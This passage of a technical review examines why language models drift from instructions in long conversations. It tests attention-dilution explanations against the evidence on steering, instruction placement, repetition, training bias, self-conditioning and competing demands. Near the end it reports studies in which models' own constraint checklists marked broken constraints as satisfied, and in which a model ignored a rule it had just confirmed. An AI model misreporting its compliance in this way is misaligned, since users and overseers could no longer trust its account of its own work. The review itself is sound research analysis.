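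Dangal and Shakya also draw on their retrieval test with invented names. At a distance of 10 tokens, LLaMA-3.2-1B ranked the right name first in 35.5% of trials and OPT-1.3B in 36.0%. At 80 tokens, LLaMA did so in 58.5% and OPT in 84.0%. OPT's lead at 80 tokens is consistent with the attention curves, because attention falls more steeply in LLaMA than in OPT, although Dangal and Shakya say it runs against them. GPT-2, with the steepest fall of the three, did worst, but three models are too few to establish a link. Accuracy in the two larger models rose with distance while attention fell, but the facts were also further apart in those trials, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

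The null result shows that more attention to a token isn't useful in itself. This gives the steering studies some support, because it suggests that their gains depend on which tokens receive the attention. But it is only indirect evidence about instructions, since a preposition doesn't tell the model what to do and these were small base models not trained to follow instructions. A proper placebo in the same model and task as a steering study would be much stronger evidence.

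### Why a successful boost does not identify the cause

Suppose a system prompt adds 2 points to the score of French words, and a user's English message adds 1 point to the score of English words. The model answers in French. If a later message adds 3 points to English words instead of 1, the model answers in English, even though the instruction still adds 2 to French. Doubling the instruction's influence would bring back the French, but the failure was caused by the stronger English message, not by a loss of attention to the instruction.

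The logic puzzles of Guardieiro and colleagues are a real example of this. The researchers caused the failures by adding misleading text, and raising attention to the rules still helped prevent them. Boosting attention also helps before a model has had much opportunity to forget. Spotlight raised compliance on single prompts, where no earlier turns separate the instruction from the answer.

A better test would restore only the attention that the instruction has lost. If the instruction's share of attention in a head falls from 10% at turn 1 to 2% at turn 8, the experimenter could raise it to 10% at turn 8 and, in a separate run, lower it to 2% at turn 1. If the lost attention causes the failure, raising it should restore the original compliance and lowering it should produce the later failures. None of these studies makes both changes, and the only one with a matched placebo measured hidden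 states rather than compliance. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that extra attention to an instruction is often enough to make a model follow it better, whatever caused the model to stop.

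## Tests that move or repeat the instruction

Developers can also strengthen an instruction by moving it closer to the answer or repeating it. This works even with commercial models, whose attention weights outsiders can't change. If models fail because an early instruction has lost attention, both changes should help, and they often do.

A gain from moving or repeating the instruction can have several causes. The instruction may be nearer to the answer, which matters if attention favours recent tokens. Extra copies may counteract the dilution of attention. A later instruction's vectors can also reflect the text before it, and this better encoding could help even if the original instruction had lost no attention.

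Comparing four prompts would separate these causes:

| Prompt | Near the answer | Extra copies | Can draw on earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction at the start | No | No | No |
| Several copies at the start | No | Yes | No |
| One instruction at the end | Yes | No | Yes |
| One instruction at the end, unable to attend to earlier text | Yes | No | No |

None of the studies below tests all four, but some rule out one or two of the causes.

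### Fine-tuning with the instruction last

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOMZ and LLaMA models on about 51,000 translations between English and German or Chinese, together with general instruction data. One version of each model trained on instruction-first examples and the other on instruction-last examples. The table shows how many BLEU points the instruction-last version gained or lost on news translation.

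| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.7B | −0.02 | +1.17 | −0.16 | +0.67 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | +0.41 | +1.22 | +0.01 | +0.60 |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | +1.09 | +0.02 | +0.67 | +0.96 |
| LLaMA-7B | +0.43 | +1.27 | +4.01 | +6.67 |
| LLaMA-13B | +0.33 | +0.19 | +0.42 | +0.49 |

LLaMA-7B gained the most, rising from 23.8 to 30.5 in English-to-Chinese translation. Liu and colleagues suspect that LLaMA benefits more in Chinese because its vocabulary splits Chinese text into single characters, which makes the sequences longer. But LLaMA-13B uses the same vocabulary and gained only half a point.

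The instruction-first LLaMA-7B may simply have trained badly. ParroT and TIM, two earlier instruction-first systems based on the same model, scored 30.3 and 30.1 on this test, almost as high as the instruction-last version. Their training differed in other ways, but they show that LLaMA-7B can score well above 23.8 with the instruction first.

Elsewhere the changes were small and sometimes negative. On a second test set, LLaMA-13B's scores fell by 0.3 and 0.5 points in the two directions between German and English. BLOOMZ-7.1B's BLEU scores rose in all four directions, but its scores fell slightly on COMET, a metric that uses a neural network to compare meaning.

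The models also translated in 12 directions that were absent from the translation training data. Here the instruction-last versions gained 0.7 points on average for BLOOMZ, 1.9 for LLaMA-7B and 1.1 for LLaMA-13B. Splitting the directions by target language reveals a pattern:

| Model | Five directions into English | Seven other directions |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.1 | +3.1 |
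| LLaMA-13B | −1.1 | +2.6 |

Every German sentence in the translation training data came with an English translation, so a model that ignores its instruction would tend to translate German into English, even when asked for French. This may be why the instruction-first LLaMA-13B scored only 4.9 from German to French, compared with 14.6 for the instruction-last version. When the target is English, this tendency does no harm, and the instruction-last format brought no gain. Liu and colleagues don't report which languages the models wrote in, but this pattern is the best evidence in the paper that the new format helps models follow instructions. It depends on few cases, though, and for BLOOMZ, German to French accounts for the entire average gain.

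On summaries of long news articles, the instruction-last format raised ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by 3.5 points in BLOOMZ-3B, 1.1 in BLOOMZ-7B and 0.6 in LLaMA-7B. These gains are harder to interpret as better instruction following, because the dataset contains a single task and a model can learn to summarise every article without using the instruction.

In the human check mentioned earlier, the instruction-last model had a failure rate of 1.7%, compared with 4.8% for the instruction-first model. One source sentence said to connect an e-reader to a power source in one of the following ways, and ended there. The instruction-first model invented two ways. A list would naturally follow such a sentence, and in the instruction-first format the response came directly after it. In the instruction-last format, the request to translate came between them.

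As with Liu and colleagues' heatmaps, dilution can't explain these gains, but nearness and better encoding both could. Training could too, because Liu and colleagues tested each model only in the format it had learned. The instruction-last models may have learned more from their examples, rather than remembering the instruction better while writing. One could train a single model on equal amounts of both formats and test it on each to separate learning from decoding. Blocking attention from the final instruction to the input would then separate nearness from encoding.

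### The Bayes argument

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to put the instruction last. Let $s$ be the instruction, $x$ the input and $r$ the response. For the instruction-last format, they expand the probability of the response with Bayes' theorem:

$$p(r\mid x,s)=\frac{p(r)\,p(x\mid r)\,p(s\mid r,x)}{p(x)\,p(s\mid x)}$$

They then assume that input and response are independent when no instruction is given, so that $p(x\mid r)\approx p(x)$, and treat $p(s\mid x)$ as a constant. This leaves

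$$p(r\mid x,s)\approx p(r)\,p(s\mid r,x)\cdot\text{const}$$

They interpret $p(r)$ as fluency and the other factor as attention to the instruction. For the instruction-first format, they expand in the other order and drop the link between response and instruction by approximating $p(s\mid r)$ as $p(s)$. This leaves $p(r)\,p(x\mid r,s)$, which they interpret as coverage of the input. They conclude that the instruction-last format makes a model learn more about instructions.

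But both expansions are exact before the approximations, and both describe the same quantity, because

$$p(x\mid r)\,p(s\mid r,x)=p(s\mid r)\,p(x\mid r,s)$$

The contrast comes entirely from the choice of which factor to drop. Suppose the input is "dog" or "cat" and the instruction asks for German or French, with all four combinations equally likely. If the input is "dog" and the instruction asks for German, the two approximations give the following results:

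| Response | Exact probability | Link to input dropped | Link to instruction dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hund | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Katze | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| chien | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| chat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither approximation describes a model that can translate. The one for instruction-last prompts gets the language right but doesn't distinguish a dog from a cat, while the one for instruction-first prompts gets the animal right but not the language.

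The independence assumption is false for translation, since a German sentence nearly determines its English source. Training doesn't support the argument either, because the loss in both formats covers only the response and so doesn't train the model to predict the instruction. Any real difference between the formats has to come from how the network processes the two orders, which the formula doesn't represent.

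### Moving the instruction in finished models

*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) moved the instruction without retraining the model, placing it before or after problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Scores changed by less than 2 percentage points and were usually higher when the instruction came after the problem. The paper suggests that the models may have seen this order more often in training. Competition problems are short, so the instruction was never far from the answer.

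Length seems to matter more in *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), a study of prompts in real applications. When the task description came before a long input, the output became more likely to stray from the task as the input grew. Placing the description after the input reduced this drift. The description's being closer to the output would explain the result, but so would better encoding, because a description placed after the input can attend to all of it.

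*MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, complicates the idea that the instruction should be close to the answer. Models chose sentences to fill gaps in a document, and they performed better as the instruction block moved closer to the gap. The model writes its answer after the whole document, so for a gap near the start, moving the instruction towards the gap moves it away from the answer. If the result holds for those gaps, the instruction helped because it was available while the model processed the relevant passage.

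A late position has a clearer advantage when two instructions conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) put conflicting instructions in realistic prompts containing an operator's system prompt of about 200 words, a user request, a file and some notes. The later instruction won more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode. In the gpt-oss models, the operator's instruction, which came first, won 76% to 85% of the time without the surrounding text and 46% to 70% with it. People often change their minds, so a model may have learned to treat the latest instruction as the valid one. A preference for the later instruction therefore doesn't have to come from weak attention to the earlier one.

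### Adding the instruction without attention

Chen and colleagues left the instruction at the front and added its content directly to the residual stream at later positions. Their method, SWIE (short for "segment-weighted instruction embedding"), first combines the hidden states of all instruction tokens into one vector $\bar h$ by taking the largest value in each dimension. A small trained network $f$ compresses this vector to 32 numbers and expands it again. The model then adds the result at every position $i$ after the instruction:

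$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+w_i\,f(\bar h),\qquad w_i=\frac{i-b_i}{L}$$

Here $b_i$ is the position where the current segment begins, and $L$ is the length of the input. The weight is zero within the instruction itself. In a 40-token input, it rises to 0.5 halfway through and almost 1 at the end. It resets to zero when the response begins and reaches about 1.5 after 60 tokens. The growing weight is meant to compensate for distance from the instruction, but the added vector is weakest in the first few words of the response, which largely determine its language.

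Chen and colleagues applied SWIE in three middle layers, where their attention analysis had found that the model neglected the instruction. It improved BLOOMZ-3b's translations in all four directions, by 0.19 to 0.51 BLEU points. In six directions without training data, the gains ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 points.

Joining three to five neighbouring sentences into longer inputs raised the average gain from 0.36 to 0.67 points, as one would expect if distance were the problem. Most of that increase came from Chinese-to-English translation, where the gain on joined sentences was 1.48 points. In the other three directions, the average gain rose only from 0.36 to 0.40.

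The benefit didn't carry over to LLaMA-7b, where SWIE lowered the score by 0.26 to 0.34 points in three of four translation directions and raised it by 0.91 from English to Chinese. BLOOMZ-7b's score rose in two directions and fell in the other two. Chance may explain much of this pattern, since the differences are small and each setting has only one reported score.

SWIE adds no tokens, and it adds the instruction's content to every later position without going through the softmax, so other text can't dilute it. In that sense, it is like placing the instruction right next to every later position. But SWIE also adds trainable parameters, which might improve translation whatever vector they receive. A fair control would feed the same network a pooled vector of the input, or a constant vector, instead of the instruction's.

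Training data made a bigger difference. Chen and colleagues also built OverMiss, a set of examples that contrast correct translations with versions that omit or invent content. Training on it improved LLaMA-7b by 0.69 to 3.12 points in all four translation directions, without changing how the model processed its instruction.

### Repeating the system prompt

Placement and repetition can greatly affect compliance. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) placed the same instructions in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool description, or repeated them. Compliance ranged from 26% when the instructions were in the tool description to 65% when they were repeated. But what an instruction asked for explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as where it appeared.

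Li and colleagues inserted another copy of the system prompt, with some probability, before each user message in conversations between two chatbots. The repetition helped most in the late rounds, where it outperformed split-softmax.

Dilution predicts that advantage. If the system prompt has $P$ tokens, each round adds $m$ others, and a copy precedes every user message, the copies' combined attention share after $r$ rounds is, with equal logits,

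$$A=\frac{rP}{rP+rm}=\frac{P}{P+m}$$

When the prompt is repeated every round, its share does not depend on the number of rounds. With a 50-token prompt and 400 tokens per round, the share stays at 11%, whereas the share of a single copy falls to 1.5% by the end of round 8. Repetition therefore stops the dilution that split-softmax only slows.

Nearness predicts the same advantage, because the latest copy is never far away. Better encoding probably contributes little for a prompt such as "Always reply in French". Putting all eight copies at the start could separate the remaining two explanations. With equal logits, they would receive the same total share of attention as the spaced copies, but none would be near the answer. Li and colleagues didn't run this comparison. Repeating the prompt also uses up the context window. Eight copies of a 1,000-token system prompt wouldn't fit into LLaMA2's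 4,096 tokens.

### When the instruction is in every message

Robinette and colleagues put the instruction into every user message, including the final request. These are the results for Llama3 70B with trivia as filler, with the gain over stating the instruction only once in brackets:

| Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the instruction | 91.8% (+8.6) | 92.1% (+10.0) | 85.4% (+7.9) |
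| Unedited | 74.6% (+12.1) | 63.9% (+11.1) | 60.7% (+11.4) |
| All violate the instruction | 75.7% (+16.8) | 53.2% (+22.1) | 31.4% (+15.4) |

Repetition helped in every case. When the replies were unedited, the gain was about the same at all three conversation lengths, and it did not grow with length for Gemma2 27B either (7.1, 4.3 and 7.1 points). If repetition worked by making up for lost attention, the gain should grow with the conversation, because a single early instruction loses more attention over 50 turns than over 10.

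The bottom row is even harder to reconcile with the attention explanation. Compliance falls from 76% to 31%, although the instruction is always right next to the request and its share of the text stays roughly constant. But the number of earlier replies that break the rule does grow. Each of those replies also follows a fresh copy of the instruction, so the model may learn from the history to ignore it.

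Robinette and colleagues also tested whether repeating the instruction after a violation improves compliance. They used conversation histories in which every reply except one, five turns before the test, followed the instruction. The model then continued the conversation, and whenever it violated the instruction, the next user message repeated it. Compliance in Gemma2 27B, averaged over the three conversation lengths, rose from 46.4% to 77.6%. The other three models gained only 4 to 7 percentage points.

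In Gemma2 27B, rewriting the bad replies to follow the rule, without repeating the rule itself, raised compliance only to 52.4%. Most of the reminder's benefit therefore didn't depend on removing the bad example. The extra tokens are also unlikely to explain it, because a reminder adds about 30 tokens to a conversation of up to 4,700. The most plausible remaining cause is the reminder's closeness to the next reply, which could be tested by placing the same reminder much earlier in the conversation.

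The size of the gain in Gemma2 27B is suspect, though. Without a remedy, the model followed the instruction in only 33.6% of cases at 25 turns, compared with 47.5% in the earlier experiment with violations in every reply. One violation shouldn't reduce compliance more than 24 do, so something else about the test may have lowered the baseline.

The same test included an attention-based remedy, which calculates attention to the instruction separately and gives it 60% of the weight in the combined output. With this remedy, compliance in Gemma2 27B was 83.1%, even higher than with reminders. In Gemma 7B, the remedy lowered compliance from 56.7% to 41.0%, mainly because the model often avoided answering, while repeating the instruction raised it to 63.3%.

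### Reminders with and without the instruction

In their study of simulated students with ADHD, Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of reminder, only one of which repeated the instruction. The first was a full copy of the persona description. The second was two sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. For the third, another language model compared the student's recent behaviour with the target and wrote specific advice. Each reminder was visible to the model for one reply and then disappeared.

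| Message | Reduction in the rate of drift | Final symptom rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Reminder to remember the persona | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full persona description | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Advice on specific behaviour | 87% | 18.9 |

Ratings started at 26 to 28 in all groups, so none of the messages stopped the drift completely. The ranges cover two schedules. Messages came either after turns 8, 16 and 24, or only when the rating had moved too far from its starting point. The second schedule had no overall advantage and didn't require fewer messages.

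The short reminder slowed the drift even though it did not repeat the persona description. Either the model could still use the original description in the system prompt, or the reminder alone was enough to make it act more in character. The reminder could change later attention queries so that they match the original description better. This explanation fits Zhu and Yuan's finding that models can usually state a rule they have just broken.

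The difference between the full description and the short reminder estimates how much a nearby copy of the description adds. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not for strong or moderate symptoms separately. Each message disappeared after one reply, so copies couldn't accumulate to counteract dilution. The full description could still help because it was nearby or because the model encoded it in the context of the conversation.

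The specific advice was the most effective, although it was only two to four sentences long. It told the model which symptoms were missing and how to show them, so it supplied new information instead of restoring the old instruction. The advice was also based on the judges' rating scale, so it may have raised the rating more than it improved the role-play. Testing a message of equal length on an unrelated subject would show how much of each effect comes from the interruption itself.

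The form of a reminder can matter as much as its place. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that receives short reminders during long programming sessions. In early trials, compliance was noticeably higher when the reminders arrived as user messages rather than system messages. Leins and colleagues also delivered their reminders as user messages, so part of the benefit may come from the role. The reminder test in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combines a prominent heading above the instruction with a closing sentence that refers back to it, so the effects of emphasis and nearness can't be separated.

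### Repeating the whole prompt

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sent the entire prompt twice. They tested seven commercial or open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on seven benchmarks. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it.

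Neither nearness nor dilution can explain this. The last copy of the instruction is as far from the answer as the only copy was before. With equal logits, its attention share at the start of the answer doesn't change either, because everything else doubles too:

$$\frac{2P}{2P+2t}=\frac{P}{P+t}$$

Making the prompt longer doesn't help by itself. When Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated prompt, accuracy did not improve.

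Better encoding fits the results well. Every token in the second copy can attend to the complete first copy. One task asks for the 25th name in a list of 50 and puts the question after the list. The model processes the first copy of the names without any information about the question, but the names in the second copy can attend to the question in the first. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%. On multiple-choice tests, repetition also helped more when the answer options came before the question than after it.

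A direct test would let each token in the second copy attend to the first copy only up to that token's own position in the instruction. If the gain disappeared, better encoding would be the cause. If it remained, the repetition itself would be helping, perhaps as emphasis.

Repeating only the question has little effect. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) gave five models the same question one, three or five times. Some scores rose by up to 6 percentage points, but the differences were not statistically significant. Putting the question both before and after the passage was no better than putting it only after. The standard prompt already placed the question last, where it was close to the answer and its tokens could attend to the whole passage. Another copy therefore brought the question no closer to the answer and did little to improve its encoding.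 The extra tokens also made no clear difference.

*PARTREP* (2026) repeats only selected tokens from the prompt, which raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 79.8% to 81.4%. This worked best when a short sentence told the model to pay attention to the repeated tokens, and less well when they followed the prompt without explanation. The repeated tokens are equally close to the answer in both cases, so their effect also depends on whether the prompt explains their purpose.

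When models reasoned before answering, repeating the whole prompt made almost no difference, with 5 improvements, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning often begins by restating the request, so the model would already have a second copy. Their tests used single questions, and they leave conversations to future work.

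## Explanations that do not rest on attention

Steering attention, moving an instruction and repeating it all tend to improve compliance, but these gains don't show why the model failed to follow the instruction. The cause could instead be the model's training, its own earlier text, competing demands, or a failure to act on an instruction it has encoded. Attention plays some part in all four, because information moves between positions only through attention. One of these explanations therefore replaces the fifth premise only if the model would still fail with the instruction's share of attention unchanged.

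### Training that rarely rewards looking back

A model learns to keep following an instruction through a long conversation only if its training rewards that. If most examples are short, or the right answer does not depend on earlier text, training does little to teach the model to use older text. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on conversations, notes that training on each round independently can lead to context forgetting.

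Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, compared how well the pretrained and chat versions of eight open models retrieved a sentence hidden in irrelevant text. Most chat versions made more errors than their pretrained counterparts when the prompt used the chat template, the special tokens that mark who wrote which part. Without the template they made far fewer errors, so fine-tuning had not erased the ability to retrieve the sentence. The template also reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the assistant's text in a middle-layer head that normally attended strongly to the user's text.

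The researchers suspect that chat models learn this role bias from questions they can already answer without the user's text. By their measure, which is itself based on attention, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular training datasets depended on the context. The conversations were also short. One dataset contained only single exchanges, and the other two averaged just over three exchanges and about 1,500 tokens per conversation.

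Training data made a large difference even with the same architecture. Llama-2-7B recalled 34% of the hidden sentence's keywords after fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 98.5% after fine-tuning on UltraChat, a synthetic dataset. Conversations in the two datasets have similar average lengths, so short training examples can't explain the gap. The test measures retrieval of a fact, and the bias concerns the user's text, so the result may not apply to instructions in a system prompt.

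This bias works at least partly through attention. When Wang, Bai and colleagues steered one head per layer back towards the user's text, Llama-2-13B's recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, compared with 95.8% without the template. Steering thus recovered 45% of the recall lost with the template, and 31% in the 7B model. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the steering strength on the same test, but steering more heads might have recovered more.

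*DIAL* (2026) describes a design that could help separate the effect of training from that of dilution. DIAL leaves the language model unchanged and gives the instruction to a small trained network, or *adapter*, instead of putting it in the prompt. At every token, the adapter edits the model's hidden state so that the next-token probabilities approach those the model would produce with the instruction in its prompt. Each training example pairs an instruction with a request, so the adapter might drift in a long conversation unlike its training examples.

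If it did, dilution in the adapter's own attention would be an unlikely cause. The adapter's attention covers only the instruction and the 16 most recent edited states, so with equal logits, an instruction of $P$ tokens always has a share of

$$A=\frac{P}{P+16}$$

For a five-token instruction this is 24%, however long the conversation gets. But the queries would still change with the conversation, and an adapter trained only on single requests may not have learned to handle queries from later turns. Retraining it with other turns before the requests, and changing nothing else, would show whether training was the cause.

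Training is therefore often an earlier cause that acts through attention, since it determines the queries and keys that produce attention weights. It would be a separate explanation if a model attended to an old instruction as strongly as before but had never learned to obey it at that distance. None of these studies isolates such a case.

### A record of the model's own slips

Just as French sentences can keep a text in French, a slip into English makes more English likely. This can cause drift even if the risk of a first slip never changes. Suppose a reply breaks the instruction with probability $a=0.02$ if the previous reply followed it, and with probability $b=0.8$ if the previous reply broke it. The proportion $x$ of replies that break the instruction then changes from one turn to the next according to

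$$x_{n+1}=a(1-x_n)+b\,x_n$$

The rate of broken instructions rises from 2% to 6.5% at the fifth reply and 8.3% at the tenth, then levels off at 9.1%. If earlier slips had no effect on later replies, the rate would stay at 2%. Falling compliance alone therefore isn't evidence that the instruction's influence is weakening.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the effect of past errors by writing them into the conversation. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn the user gave a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. An answer counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

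When Sinha and colleagues put more errors into the history, the models were less accurate at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*. The histories had the same format and number of turns, so dilution can't explain the difference. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests a separate effect of length. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect with that history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

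Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the software removed earlier reasoning from the context. Removing old turns also helped models that answered directly, but asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Reasoning doesn't always help, though, as Li, Yu and colleagues found that it often makes models worse at following formatting constraints.

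These errors are arithmetic mistakes rather than broken instructions. The best evidence that self-conditioning affects instruction following is still the experiment by Robinette and colleagues with edited conversation histories. Llama3 70B lost far more compliance when its earlier replies broke the rule than when they all followed it. Self-conditioning can't explain why it still lost some compliance when they all followed the rule, or why Gemma2 27B lost similar amounts whatever the history contained.

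Slips also don't always compound. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit at turns 2 and 3 as the user's requests increasingly conflicted with it. A reminder at turn 4 restored compliance at once, although the overlong replies were still in the context. But *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. One difference may be that a reminder clearly corrects the model, which ordinary conversation often doesn't do.

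Self-conditioning also depends on attention, since past slips influence later tokens through it. But a model may fail because it attends to its earlier slips, even if it attends to the instruction as much as before. Lost attention to the instruction could still have caused the first slip. One could test this by measuring, only in conversations without any slips so far, whether the risk of a first slip rises with length and falls when attention to the instruction is restored.

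### Several demands at once

Instructions can also fail in short prompts, when a model has to satisfy several demands at once. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* added further tasks to 90 prompts that each combined a writing task with a formatting rule, such as avoiding commas. Without the added tasks, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B followed the rule in 86% to 89% of answers. Adding one maths problem lowered compliance by 3 to 11 percentage points, and adding five lowered it by 17 to 20.

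The extra text that comes with more tasks doesn't seem to explain the whole loss. Prompt and answer together averaged about 1,540 tokens with five maths problems and 1,520 with a news article to summarise, but compliance was 67% to 72% with the problems and 78% to 87% with the article. The figures for five problems are imprecise because each comes from only 54 answers.

A second experiment varied the number of formatting rules. A response counted as compliant only if it followed all of them. Each entry below comes from about 20 responses.

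| Rules | o4-mini, no maths / three problems | DeepSeek-V3.1, no maths / three problems | Llama-3.3-70B, no maths / three problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 97% | 100% / 85% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 95% / 85% | 85% / 70% | 100% / 85% |
| 3 | 97% / 62% | 100% / 70% | 95% / 85% |
| 5 | 55% / 33% | 65% / 65% | 95% / 75% |

Joint compliance makes the decline look steeper than it is for each rule. If a model follows each of five rules independently with probability $p$, it follows all five with probability $p^5$, so a joint rate of 55% requires only $p=0.89$. Since o4-mini followed single rules every time, the rules still interfered with each other somewhat, but on this assumption its compliance with each rule fell by about 11 points, not 45.

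Formatting rules can also lower accuracy on the task itself. On single problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, adding a rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9%, and the other two models lost 3 and 11 points. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, but this comparison is misleading because the 93% is for single problems without a rule and the 27% is for sets of three with one. Sets of three weren't tested without a rule, so the rule's effect on them is unknown. o4-mini also scored 54% on sets of five, twice its score on sets of three, which we wouldn't expect from interference alone.

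The paper also classifies 187 cases in which a model solved the added task but broke a rule it had followed without that task. In 55 of them, the model kept the rule in one part of the answer and dropped it in another. For example, DeepSeek avoided commas while rewriting a sentence and then used two in its arithmetic. In 44 cases, the required ending appeared in the middle of the response. One prompt asked for a rap song ending in "Peace!", with no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song correctly and then wrote the summary. Many users would accept this answer, so some of these failures may reflect an unclear instruction rather than forgetting.

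Adding a heading and a reminder raised compliance to at least 90%, which is consistent with the rule having lost attention, but that version of the prompt also dropped the original writing task. In the experiment with several rules, where the prompts differed only in a closing reminder, the reminder raised average joint compliance by just 2 to 6 points. This suggests that much of the larger gain came from removing a competing task.

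*Did You Forget What I Asked?* attributes the failures to hidden states dominated by the task, and suggests that reminders work by drawing attention back to the rule. The experiments recorded only the models' answers, so they tested neither idea. Demands could compete through attention, because each adds tokens to the same softmax. Qi and colleagues found that attention to constraints rises most in wrong answers, which might reflect such a trade-off. The competition could equally arise later, when the network combines what attention has gathered into a single prediction.

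More capable models follow instructions better under a heavy load of constraints. In *LIFT* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano both scored close to 1 under the lightest load. Under the heaviest loads, GPT-5.5 stayed above 0.7, while GPT-5 nano fell to between 0.2 and 0.5.

### Instructions that a model encodes but doesn't act on

Information from an instruction may reach the position where the model is writing and still be outweighed there by other influences on the next token. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) examined this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,500 short prompts that forbade the most natural one-word answer. For example, the model might have to complete "The capital of France is" without using "Paris".

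Let $P_0$ be the probability of the forbidden word when the prompt doesn't forbid it. Across 40,000 answers, the probability of a violation was approximately

$$\Pr(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

This gives 5% when $P_0$ is 0 and 45% when it is 1. The stronger the model's initial preference for the word, the more often the instruction failed, although results varied widely between prompts.

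Attention hardly differed between successes and failures. For prompts with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the forbidden word inside the instruction received an average of 1.2% of the attention in successes and 1.1% in failures. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. Successes and failures diverged only in the last six of 28 layers. Without the instruction, the final probability of the forbidden word's first token was 93% in the prompts that succeeded and 94% in those that failed. With the instruction, the probability fell to 22% in the successes but only to 86% in the failures.

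The largest measured difference between failures and successes was in the MLPs. In the last layer, the MLP added 12.4 to the forbidden word's output score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Rana then replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction. In the last layer, this raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38 in successes. In failures, replacing the state in late layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so in those cases the instruction had apparently made the word more likely by mentioning it.

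This is good evidence that an instruction can fail without receiving less attention. Attention is still part of the explanation, however, because it carries the instruction to the answer position, where the MLPs respond to it. The averages over all heads could also hide a few important ones. Since the prompts were short and the answers were single words, these failures aren't instruction forgetting in the strict sense.

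A similar conflict could still produce drift. As a conversation fills with English, the model's preference for an English reply may grow until a constant push towards French is no longer enough to outweigh it. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

For longer exchanges, the evidence comes mainly from models' outputs. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026) describes a model that had confirmed its constraints point by point, including a rule to reply only "Received" when given code. When the user then pasted some code, the model rewrote it.

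*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), the study of research proposals mentioned earlier, asked models to include a checklist of their constraints with the final proposal. Across five commercial models, a judging model found 282 cases in which a proposal stretched or broke a constraint. The constraint appeared in the model's own checklist in up to 229 of these cases. The checklist marked it as satisfied in 223, and no checklist flagged a problem.

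Over the same number of turns, models followed the constraints better when the user only wrote "Continue" than when the user kept asking for a more novel or elaborate proposal. The content of the requests therefore mattered, as the competition account would predict. Repeating the constraints after turns 2 and 4 lowered non-compliance from 55% to 36% in Qwen3-235B but hardly changed it in Llama-3.3-70B (93% to 92%). Inattention to the original brief could explain the Qwen result more easily than the Llama result.

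Kruthof rules out forgetting partly because the conversations never filled more than 6.3% of the context window. That excludes truncation but not dilution, which depends on the number of tokens, not on how much of the window they fill. In a window of 128,000 tokens, 6.3% is about 8,000 tokens. Most of the non-compliant proposals only stretched a constraint, and the rates depended heavily on which model acted as judge.

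Researchers can look for an encoded instruction with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from hidden states. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used probes to predict which of five ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often the model avoided each ingredient. The model's own answer to a direct question was more accurate than any probe. These results only weakly support the idea that hidden states contain much more about a constraint than the model expresses.

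*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer example of information that never reaches the output. Researchers told models to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence. The word was detectable in the hidden states of every model, but in some, including Claude Opus 4.1, it had disappeared by the final layer. The models were following instructions, so the result shows only that a model can represent something without expressing it.

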